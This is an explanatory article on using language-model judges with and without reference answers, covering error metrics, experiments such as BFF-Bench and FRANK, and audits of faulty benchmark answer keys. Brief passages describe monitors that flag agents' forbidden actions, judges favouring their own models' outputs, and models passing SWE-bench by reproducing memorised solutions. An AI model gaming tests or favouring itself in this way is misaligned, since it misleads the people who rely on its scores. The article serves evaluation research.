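# Judging AI outputs with and without a reference answer

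## What a judge is given, and how its errors are counted

Language models now produce far more text and code than people can check by hand, so developers leave much of the checking to a judge. A judge is anything that reads an output and returns a verdict or a score. It can be a short program, another language model, or a person. In reference-based judging, the judge compares the output with a reference, which is an answer that someone already trusts to be right. A reference-free judge has no such answer and must reach its verdict from the question and the output, perhaps with other evidence.

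Reference-based judging is the older practice. BLEU (2002), a metric for machine translation, and ROUGE (2004), a metric for summaries, score a text by counting the word sequences it shares with a human-written one. Human-written references are expensive, and Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, add that many tasks need several because the same information can take many equally good forms. In 2023 researchers began to use language models as judges on a large scale. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) dates the change to projects such as MT-Bench, where strong models ranked answers to open-ended questions, and G-Eval, which used no references. Reference answers became common again when the Tülu 3 training recipe (2024) and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) popularized training that rewards a model when its final answer matches a known one.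 Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe this return in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such rewards and their faults.

### One question, judged two ways

For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked financial professionals to write 160 questions with worked answers, which took about an hour each. One question in the resulting collection, BFF-Bench, concerns IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. In it, Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 on each of 31 March 2024 and 31 March 2025. The task is to work out what her accounts for the year to 31 December 2023 should show.

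Telephones count as low-value assets, so the standard permits a simple treatment that spreads the payments over the life of the lease. The three payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense for that year is $7,875. Abigail has paid only $3,000 of it, so she accrues the other $4,875, which means she records it as a cost incurred but not yet paid.

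Suppose a model answers that the expense is $3,000, because that is what Abigail paid in 2023. Write q for the question, r for the model's output and g for the reference. A reference-free judge computes R(q, r). To reject the $3,000, it has to apply the rule that the cost builds up over time, whatever the payment dates, and get the arithmetic right. A reference-based judge computes R(q, g, r). It can reject the answer without any knowledge of accounting, because 3,000 does not match the reference, 7,875. The notation follows *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), except that *VerifyBench* writes gt instead of g. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) had already made the same distinction for metrics that score translations and summaries.

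When a language model is the judge, the prompts for judging with and without a reference answer may differ by only a few lines. Krumdick and colleagues used two nearly identical prompts. In one, they gave the judge the worked answer, told it that this answer was always correct and asked it to begin by comparing the model's answer with it. In the other, they warned the judge that it would see only the model's answer and asked it to look for mistakes. Their judges agreed more closely with the experts when given the worked answer.

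### Reference, source, rubric and gold label

Several other things can sit beside an output on the judge's desk, and the literature is careless about their names.

A source is material that the output has to be consistent with. For Abigail's question, it could be the text of IFRS 16 or the lease contract. Neither contains the figure $7,875, so the judge would still have to derive it. Translation shows how a source differs from a reference. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, the source is a German sentence about a man who is not ill and merely has "einen mächtigen Kater". The reference is a human translation, which says he has quite a hangover. The machine's output says he has a powerful cat, because *Kater* can mean either "hangover" or "cat". A judge that reads only the source has to know the idiom, while a judge that has the reference can read the meaning there. Since a source belongs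 to the task, it counts as part of q, and a judge that has a source but no reference is still reference-free.

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes the usual way to calculate a score, which is to add up the points for the criteria that the output meets, including any negative points, and divide by the total of the positive points. A rubric for the lease might give two points for spreading the payments over two years, two for the expense of $7,875 and one for the accrual of $4,875, and subtract two for treating the first payment as the whole expense. An output that spreads the payments and gives the correct expense but omits the accrual scores 4 out of 5.

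The second and third of those criteria quote the reference answer, so a rubric can contain parts of one, although a criterion such as "explains the treatment clearly" contains none. This overlap is often deliberate. In *RubricHub* (2026), for example, a language model uses a question and its reference answer to write between 3 and 25 penalty criteria.

A gold label is a trusted verdict on a particular output, such as "wrong" for the answer of $3,000. It is used to measure the judge's accuracy and is never shown to the judge. Yan and colleagues keep the label separate from the reference by storing each test item as a question, a reference, an output and a label. But the label can still depend on the reference if the people who label the outputs use it. The experts who labelled answers for Krumdick and colleagues were given the reference and told to grade as if it were correct, and to note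 any error they found. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but an undetected mistake in a reference would pass into the gold label, and a judge given the same reference would then be marked correct for repeating the mistake.

Research papers use "reference" and "gold" in different ways, so readers have to check what each paper means. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines a "reference-based" setting that covers reference answers, expert reports and task-specific evidence, although the evidence is a source. Its "reference judgments" are gold labels. Krumdick and colleagues use "gold response" to mean a reference, while other work uses "golden set" to mean a collection of outputs with gold labels.

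### One output at a time, or two

A pointwise verdict labels a single output "correct" or "incorrect", or scores it on a scale. A pairwise verdict identifies the better of two outputs, sometimes with a tie allowed, and a listwise verdict ranks several. Each type can be used with or without a reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), for instance, supplies references mainly to pairwise judges.

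Pairwise verdicts hold less information than pointwise scores. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that pointwise scores for two outputs show which one wins, but knowing the winner doesn't show which criteria either output met. If one model books $3,000 for Abigail's telephones and another books $10,500, a pairwise judge may well prefer one of them even though both are wrong.

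Comparing outputs also seems to make judges more sensitive to spurious cues, which are features that affect the verdict but have no bearing on quality. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers on which a judge had already stated a preference and rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Across four openly available models, the pairwise verdict flipped in about 35% of cases, while the order flipped in about 9% when the same models scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The experiment measured changes from the judge's own earlier verdict and had no gold labels for these answers, so a flip is not always an error. Separate scores may also flip less partly because they are coarse. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip, and in a second test, on answers constructed to be equal in quality, separate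 scores tied 85% to 93% of the time.

### Where judges work

Training is the most consequential use of a judge. In reinforcement learning, a judge gives each of a model's outputs a score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. A conventional reward model, which developers train on human preferences, computes the reward from q and r alone. Where a question has an answer key, the reference can enter through a rule checker, a program that extracts the final answer and tests whether it equals g, or through a model verifier, a language model that decides whether the two agree. Gupta and Joshi put test suites for computer code in the same class as answer keys; a test suite does a similar job, though it is not itself an answer.

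Debate is meant for questions that the judge could not settle alone. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Giving the judge a reference answer would defeat the purpose. In experiments, researchers have the right answer but normally withhold it from the judge and use it as the gold label, to count how often the judge sided with the debater who defended it. They could also use it in training, to reward the judge for correct decisions.

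An agent is a model that acts by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A monitor reads the record of those actions, and sometimes the agent's written reasoning, and flags harmful or forbidden conduct. It usually has sources, such as the user's instructions and a list of permissions. A reference is harder to obtain because most tasks have many legitimate solutions. The nearest equivalents are the record of a correct run of the same task, or a known result to compare with the agent's.

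Grading is used for outputs too long to judge by checking only the final answer, such as proofs, research reports and medical advice. The reference is typically a solution written by an expert, and a rubric determines partial credit. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) uses both, with a judge that scores one student's solution at a time. Other graders have only the rubric. HealthBench, for example, pairs each of 5,000 health conversations with criteria that a physician wrote for it, according to *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026).

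### Counting the errors

In this example with invented numbers, a judge has returned a verdict on each of 100 answers to accounting questions like Abigail's. According to the gold labels, 60 of the answers are right and 40 are wrong.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the gold labels on 55 + 25 answers, or 80%. Some of that is luck. A judge that accepted 70 answers at random would accept a right one with probability 0.70 × 0.60 and reject a wrong one with probability 0.30 × 0.40, which makes 54% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance the judge covers:

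κ = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Neither figure shows that the judge accepted far more wrong answers than it rejected right ones. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 15 of 40, or 37.5%. The false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, here 5 of 60, or 8.3%. It is easy to confuse the false positive rate with the share of accepted answers that were wrong, here 15 of 70, or 21%, which depends on how many wrong answers there were to begin with.

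When a monitor flags a run, that counts as a positive verdict. The monitor's false positive rate is therefore the share of harmless runs it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful runs it misses.

Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, combines the two rates by subtracting both from one:

J = 1 − 0.375 − 0.083 = 0.54

A perfect judge has a J of 1, a coin toss has a J of 0, and a judge with a negative J would do better with its verdicts reversed. Balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1) / 2, gives the same information on a more familiar scale. It is the average of the share of right answers accepted (91.7%) and the share of wrong answers rejected (62.5%), which here is 77.1%.

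*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows why J matters. Suppose the judge in the table evaluates two models, one right 60% of the time and the other 70%. It will score them at about 70% and 75.4%, because the true gap of ten points is multiplied by J and shrinks to 5.4. Gupta and Joshi note that the same factor scales the learning signal when a judge with random errors supplies the reward in training.

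J, balanced accuracy and the two error rates also stay the same when the share of right answers changes, but agreement and kappa do not. If the same judge, with unchanged error rates, graded 1,000 answers of which 960 were right, its agreement would rise to 90.5% and its kappa would fall to 0.30, while J would still be 0.54. A judge that accepted everything would reach 96% agreement on that set. Krumdick and colleagues report kappa, so their figures can't be fairly compared with kappas from a dataset with a very different share of right answers. Pairwise tests mostly avoid the problem, because one answer in each pair wins and plain accuracy can be compared with a baseline of 50%.

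J is not the right measure for every purpose. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 15% of the other responses. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 8%. B has the higher accuracy, at 0.90 against 0.85, but A has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49. A is better for comparing how often different models misbehave. But it raises 64 more false alarms than B while catching 16 more violations, so a team that has to investigate every flag by hand might reasonably choose B. The calculation also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it evaluates, and Collot and colleagues warn that this fails when a language model favours its own outputs or those of related models.

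## Deciding whether a reference will help

A reference can be expensive (each BFF-Bench question took an hour of expert work), so a team should find out early whether one would make its judge more accurate. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give the same judge the same outputs with and without a reference. In some experiments the reference turns a judge that does little better than chance into a fairly good one, and in others it makes a good judge much worse. The effect depends mostly on whether the judge could have answered the question itself and whether the task has only one acceptable answer.

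### Could the judge answer the question itself?

Krumdick and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the questions a judge could answer from those it could not. They collected 1,200 answers from six language models to the 160 finance questions in BFF-Bench and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Each answer's gold label was based on three expert marks, and the researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then judged the rest. Since these five had also answered the questions, the experts' marks showed which questions each judge had got right. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, answered 68% of the finance questions correctly.

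The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts, as Cohen's kappa, when it graded one answer at a time.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, with reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
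| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions they could not answer, the judges did little better than chance until they saw an expert's answer, which raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the reference raised its kappa less, from 0.46 to 0.59. The other four judges show the same pattern. The margins of error are wide (about 0.14 either way for GPT-4o on the questions it got wrong), but the 0.65 rise is far larger.

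The fair comparison in the table is between the two columns for the same group of questions, because the judge graded the same answers in both. Comparing different groups is less reliable because kappa depends on the share of right answers, which is probably lower for the harder questions. So although 0.81 is higher than 0.59, the table does not show that GPT-4o judges better on questions it can't answer.

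Abigail's lease shows how a judge's own mistakes can affect its verdicts. If the judge would itself record $3,000 as the expense for 2023, it will tend to accept a model's answer of $3,000 and reject the correct answer of $7,875. With a reference, the judge only has to compare two figures. In a sign of this problem, Krumdick and colleagues found that judges, on average, accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. A human-written reference reduced both error rates and narrowed that gap. But judges do not always follow a reference, and Lee and colleagues (2026) found that scores become unreliable when the reference contradicts what the judge already believes.

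Testing such a judge on a sample of questions with known answers might show that it fails on a third of them, but the team using it still won't know which of the remaining questions it will get wrong. For a hard set of questions, it is therefore safest to supply references for all of them unless the judge gets nearly everything in the sample right. The judges in this experiment date from 2024, and current models could presumably answer many more of the 160 questions, so they would need fewer references. But people who test the strongest models deliberately choose questions that those models find hard.

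### Small judges with the answer, large judges without it

A judge with a reference can outperform a much stronger judge without one. Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered fewer than half of the finance questions correctly, but with the human-written references it agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without them.

VerifyBench gives a more extreme example. For this test set, Yan and colleagues gathered 1,000 questions with short, definite answers, such as a number, a formula, a multiple-choice letter or a brief phrase. Each question comes with one right and one wrong output, so random guessing would score 50%. They ran 12 judges with and without the reference, and eleven scored 5.6 to 19 percentage points lower without it. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. The smallest Qwen3 judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 81.1% with the reference,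 slightly above the 80.2% that the largest, with 235 billion, scored without it.

These results probably overstate how much a reference helps judging in general, because Yan and colleagues excluded proofs and open-ended questions. The questions that remained could be judged by comparing the output with a known answer. The judge must also be capable enough to use the reference. Llama 3.2 1B scored about 44% both with and without it, so it apparently couldn't use the answer at all.

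A short reference may be enough. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy stayed the same when the researchers cut the reference short and dropped when they removed it.

A judge without a reference answer can sometimes work out the answer itself if it can reason before giving a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared this with supplying a reference. The judges were small Qwen 3 models, which picked the better answer in each pair from the RewardBench test set, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references. On reasoning problems, the 4-billion-parameter judge chose correctly 77.1% of the time when it answered at once, 85.7% when it answered at once with a reference, and 96.1% when it reasoned without one. On difficult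 chat questions, the three figures were 60.1%, 70.3% and 78.8%. On easy chat questions, the judge was right 95.1% of the time when it answered at once, with or without a reference.

So it makes sense to let the judge reason before paying anyone to write references. But reasoning can replace a reference only when it leads the judge to the right answer, and it did not always score higher. On safety questions, the same judge scored 90.0% with a reference and 87.7% with reasoning. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 64.0% to 57.1% on easy chat when it had a reference.

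### Lenient without a reference, strict with one

A judge without a reference tends to give wrong answers too much credit. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this when they tested judges in three languages for *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. When they compared a subset of the outputs with human marks, the reversals generally brought the judge closer to the human verdict.

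*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) offers an explanation. In its experiments, 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time, and the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. Most responses look strong in isolation because language models write fluently even when they are wrong, and a judge with nothing to compare them with has little reason to rate them lower.

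Higher scores without a reference don't always mean the judge is lenient, though. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied voice assistants that respond to a request by calling a tool, such as a hotel search, and filling in its inputs. Two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the outputs of three assistants on 313 requests, once with the correct call as a reference and once without it. Averaged over the two judges, scores rose without the reference from 69.6% to 76.6% for GPT-Realtime-1.5, from 77.4% to 83.6% for Qwen3-Omni and from 80.4% to 85.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

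In one case, a user asked for the capital of Jamaica, and the assistant correctly answered Kingston. The reference was a call to a search tool with the query "capital of Jamaica". Both judges rejected the reply when they saw the reference and accepted it when they didn't. Which verdict is right depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants every fact to come from its own database has good reason to reject the reply, but it was a good answer for the user. Laskar and colleagues suggest that many of the extra rejections were like this. Their human check compared the two judges with each other, not judging with and without a reference, so it doesn't show how many of the extra acceptances were mistakes.

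A judge may not need the reference if the aim is only to rank models. When Laskar and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores, the three assistants finished in the same order with and without the reference. But the order changed when GPT-5 was the only judge, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scoring above Qwen3-Omni with the reference (78.8% to 77.1%) and below it without (81.1% to 83.4%). Without the reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the assistant from its own family 8 points higher than GPT-5 did, but with the reference the gap was only 3 points. This fits the finding by Krumdick and colleagues that references reduce a judge's preference for its own answers.

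References also make judges agree more often. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, two judges reached the same verdict 81.4% of the time, on average, with a reference and 76.6% without one. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that three language models scored 5.5, 6.0 and 5.5, while three human examiners scored it 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 did so because the candidate had left out the legal provision that decided the case. The models identified the same omission but still gave the essay a middling score. Close agreement among models can hide a question that divides experts, in this case how heavily an omission should count.

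### Does the task have one acceptable answer?

Nearly all the references so far have been answers that a good output must match. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge outputs from one task where a good output must match the reference and one with many acceptable outputs.

The first test used 500 questions from HaluEval, each with a correct answer, an invented one and a passage containing the relevant facts. With neither the passage nor the reference, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645. The passage alone raised this to 0.852 and the reference alone to 0.919. When the judge already had the passage, adding the reference raised accuracy by about 0.05.

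Part of this success is automatic, because a correct answer in HaluEval repeats the reference. A judge that can match text will rarely reject correct answers, and this one rejected only 4.4% of them. Kumar and colleagues consider the share of invented answers caught a fairer measure. On that measure, the judge did only slightly better with the reference (88.2%) than with the passage (85.0%).

The low starting point also makes the reference look more helpful. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.145 higher when it saw only the answer than when it also saw the question. It rejected 54% of the correct answers with the question and 20% without it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and reject any that differed. This is only a possible explanation, because the two prompts also differed in wording. If it is right, a judge without a reference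 can end up using a bad one of its own. Adding the reference raised balanced accuracy by about 0.27 over the judge that saw the question and answer, but by only about 0.13 over the judge that saw the answer alone.

The second test used FRANK, a collection of news summaries in which people have marked whether each sentence is faithful to the original article. The judge had to find the unfaithful sentences in 310 summaries. The reference was a summary written by a person, and the source was the original article.

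| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | False sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 93% | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | about 95% | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 84% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 93% | 70% |

The judge did no better with only the reference than with nothing. Adding the reference to the article wiped out most of the improvement from the article alone, and the share of correct sentences the judge flagged rose from 31% to 70%.

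For example, suppose a newspaper reports that a town will close its bridge for £4 million of repairs and reopen it in May. The reference summary mentions the closure and the cost, while a model's summary mentions the closure and the reopening date. The judge doesn't find the reopening date in the reference, so it reports an error, even though the date is in the article.

The judge in the fourth row had the article and could have looked up the date. Kumar and colleagues think it relied on the reference because two short summaries are easier to compare than a summary and a long article, but they did not measure this separately. They counted a sentence as flagged if the judge complained about it in any of three runs, which increases wrong flags in every row. But the fall from 0.769 is too large to be noise, since two further runs with both texts gave 0.619 and 0.627. The main limitation is that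 the result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries.

References help in translation, even though it also allows many acceptable outputs. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) discusses experiments by Huang and colleagues in which giving judges the reference generally improved their agreement with people more than giving them the source sentence did. The judges were better at comparing two texts in one language than at reasoning across two languages, but they often failed when choosing the better translation required the source sentence.

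Translations and summaries probably behave differently because good translations of a sentence vary in wording but have to convey the same content, whereas good summaries of an article can select different facts. If so, the number of acceptable outputs matters less than whether they all contain the same information. Someone building a judge can consider how often a good output would include a fact missing from the reference. If this is common, a judge that treats the reference as its evidence will reject many of those outputs.

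### Choosing between two outputs

References can still help with open-ended tasks when the judge instead chooses the better of two responses. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* describes an experiment in which 11 openly available models did this for instructions from five datasets, including one of summaries. Human annotators' choices served as the gold labels. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote the references for most of the experiment.

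| What the prompt told the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reference, basic instructions | 72.3% |
| No reference, fuller instructions | 73.7% |
| Reference, with little guidance on using it | 74.0% |
| Reference, choose the response more similar to it | 77.7% |
| Reference, with detailed guidance on using it | 79.1% |

A reference barely helped without guidance on how to use it. The detailed prompt told the judge that the reference was a correct and effective response, and asked it to check facts against the reference, especially numbers, and to consider how closely each response matched its quality. With this prompt and a reference, the judge reached 79.1%, 5.4 points above the 73.7% that the researchers' own prompt achieved without a reference. This is a fairer comparison than the usual headline one, which starts from 72.3% and includes some gain from better instructions in general.

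The gain from a reference depended on the judge, as Krumdick and colleagues also found. Mistral 7B, the weakest of the 11, improved from 61.2% to 69.6% with the reference. Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest, improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B lost about a point. A reference from GPT-4o gave the weaker judges some of GPT-4o's ability, which the strongest judges needed less. In a separate trial on deliberately misleading pairs, references edited by people also improved stronger judges, including GPT-4o.

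On the dataset of summaries, the detailed prompt with a reference scored 74.5%, and the best prompt without one scored 71.0%. This appears to be the opposite of the result on FRANK, but the judge there had a different task. It searched a single summary for false sentences, so it could wrongly flag any true sentence that was missing from the reference. A judge comparing two summaries only has to choose the better one. If both include true details that are missing from the reference, the judge may penalize both and still choose correctly.

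The gold labels differed as well. Annotators choosing the response they prefer consider its length, its focus and how well it follows the instruction, and a reference gives the judge an example of all three. None of these determines whether a particular sentence is true. The detailed prompt also told the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. That is reasonable for predicting the choices of people who dislike padding, but in a search for false statements it would cause the same mistake the judge made on FRANK.

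This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither experiment gave the same judge both jobs on the same summaries. The number of outputs probably doesn't explain the whole difference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* also reports gains when the judge scores one response at a time, so it may matter more whether the judge is assessing overall quality or looking for individual errors. The prompt could also matter. Kumar and colleagues changed only the material they were testing, and a judge told to expect some true sentences to be missing from the reference might have done better.

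### The lease, a summary and a poem

The lease question is the easiest case. Any correct answer has to give an expense of $7,875 and an accrual of $4,875, so a reference can't lead the judge to reject a good answer for being different. A judge that gets nearly all of a sample of similar questions right may do well enough without one, by its own reasoning, although the results from Krumdick and colleagues suggest that a reference will still help a little.

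Whether to include a reference when judging a summary depends on what the verdict is for. A newspaper that wants to catch false statements before publication should give the judge the article and leave out the reference summary. A developer who wants to know which of two summaries readers would prefer may benefit from a reference if the prompt explains how to use it.

A request for a poem has no correct answer, and a good poem may share only its subject with the reference, so a judge that looked for agreement would penalize originality. When the judge compares two poems, a reference poem might still show what standard or style the reader has in mind, but the experiments above give little direct evidence about creative writing.

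In doubtful cases, a small trial is better than a general rule. Kranti and Vajjala recommend checking a judge against references on a sample before using it without references. The team can use the same sample to decide whether to supply references at all, if people also mark the outputs and the team compares their marks with the judge's verdicts with and without references.

| Task | Could the judge do it alone? | Would good outputs all agree with the reference? | Decision |
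|---|---|---|---|
| Lease question, judge unreliable on IFRS 16 | No | Yes | Supply the reference |
| Lease question, judge reliable on similar questions | Usually | Yes | Let the judge reason; add a reference if one already exists |
| Finding false sentences in a news summary | Only with the article | No, they select different facts | Supply the article without the reference |
| Choosing the better of two summaries | Partly | No | Try a reference with instructions for using it; keep it if agreement with people improves |
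| Judging a poem | There is no set answer to find | No | Judge without a reference, and check the verdicts against readers' preferences |

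## Obtaining a reference and checking that it is right

A team that wants references can pay an expert to write them, have a strong model write them, or reuse the answer key of an existing dataset. For code, it can use a test suite instead. These methods differ widely in cost, and none is reliably correct. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found faults in more than a quarter of the items in several well-known test sets, including sets that experts had written and reviewed.

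### Where references come from

Reference answers from experts take the most time to obtain. The hour spent on each BFF-Bench question included checking the answer, and harder questions take longer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem in its collection of very difficult mathematics problems takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve, and some take days. A reviewer who checks an answer by solving the problem again has to spend about as long, so reviewers are strongly tempted to check less thoroughly.

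Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert questions in many subjects. The organizers offered prize money for questions, kept those that leading models failed and put them through two rounds of review (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). But the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

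Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong reference answer, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The organizers discard those 760 questions and keep 190. They also keep nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. In this hypothetical example, the share of questions with wrong reference answers rises from 5% to about 21%.

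A model can write a reference in seconds, but it makes mistakes on the hard questions where a judge most needs help. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 mathematics and reasoning references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning. They also had judges write their own references. When GPT-4o chose between two answers to a question it could not answer itself, its agreement with experts was poor without a reference (a kappa of 0.30) and worse with one it had written (0.16).

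Existing answer keys cost almost nothing, but their errors come with them. Gupta and Joshi collected several estimates:

- About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, were wrong.
- In a sample of Text2SQL data, where the task is to turn a question into a database query, 62% of the items had annotation errors.
- About 20% of the labels in PRM800K were wrong. These labels mark individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, so they are closer to gold labels than to references.

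A key can also be incomplete. In one study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of them were right. Either the key had left out an acceptable answer or the checking program had failed to recognize one.

Code usually comes with a test suite, but developers write those tests to check one particular change, so they may pass a wrong program or fail a correct one that works differently. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, the measured success of models fell by as much as 28.9%, because programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. Tests written by a model can have the opposite problem and reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of one set of model-written tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

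### What the audits found

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for research, audited the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers and released a smaller, vetted set. The exam's organizers then did their own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 questions as released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. About half of the answers to the 1,832 questions that did not pass were valid, and many of the faults were in the explanations. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers mostly could not tell whether an answer was right.

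One correction concerns speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes the next piece of text and a larger model accepts it with probability min(1, p/d), where p and d are the probabilities that the large and draft models give it. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model is used as both. The original reference answer was a rate below 1, because hardware introduces small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, since p and d are equal in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer, so the more basic fault may be that the question did not specify whether to ignore those differences.

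The corrections raised the score of every model tested. GPT-5.2 went from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full text-only exam, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Some of the second increase is to be expected, because a correct answer scores nothing against a wrong key. The reviewers also consulted models' solutions when making corrections, which may have favoured the models slightly. But the seven models with published before-and-after scores ranked in the same order on both versions.

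FrontierMath's references were no more reliable, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in all. Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores rose for all models and rankings stayed similar. Even one error can matter in a small test. The hardest tier has 48 private problems, each worth about two percentage points, and a changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a grading fault that affected scores on one of them.

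The best-known audit in software is of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model must fix each bug, and its fix must pass tests that it never sees. Three engineers had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. That percentage does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI did not choose the problems at random, but at least 82 of the 500 were faulty.

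In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One problem called for a program to read Python type hints, and its tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not part of the problem. One set of tests covered three bugs, but the description given to the model mentioned only one.

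OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the published solutions. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly when given a short hint. A model that has seen a solution may pass by reproducing an arbitrary name that the tests require, so its success does not show that the tests are fair. Teams should keep their references private where possible.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set rather than repairing it, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but an audit found that set little better. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

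### What a wrong reference does to the verdict

To measure how much a bad reference harms judging, Krumdick and colleagues gave five judges several kinds of reference for questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. To make the wrong references, people edited the experts' answers to reach a different conclusion in the same style. The table gives the judges' average agreement with the experts, with margins of error between 0.06 and 0.08.

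| Reference given to the judge | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct by people | 0.61 |
| Correct answer to some other question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's answer, edited to be subtly wrong | 0.21 |

An irrelevant reference made little difference, presumably because the judges could see that it was irrelevant. A subtly wrong reference was much worse than none because it led judges to reject many correct answers, although they still accepted few wrong ones.

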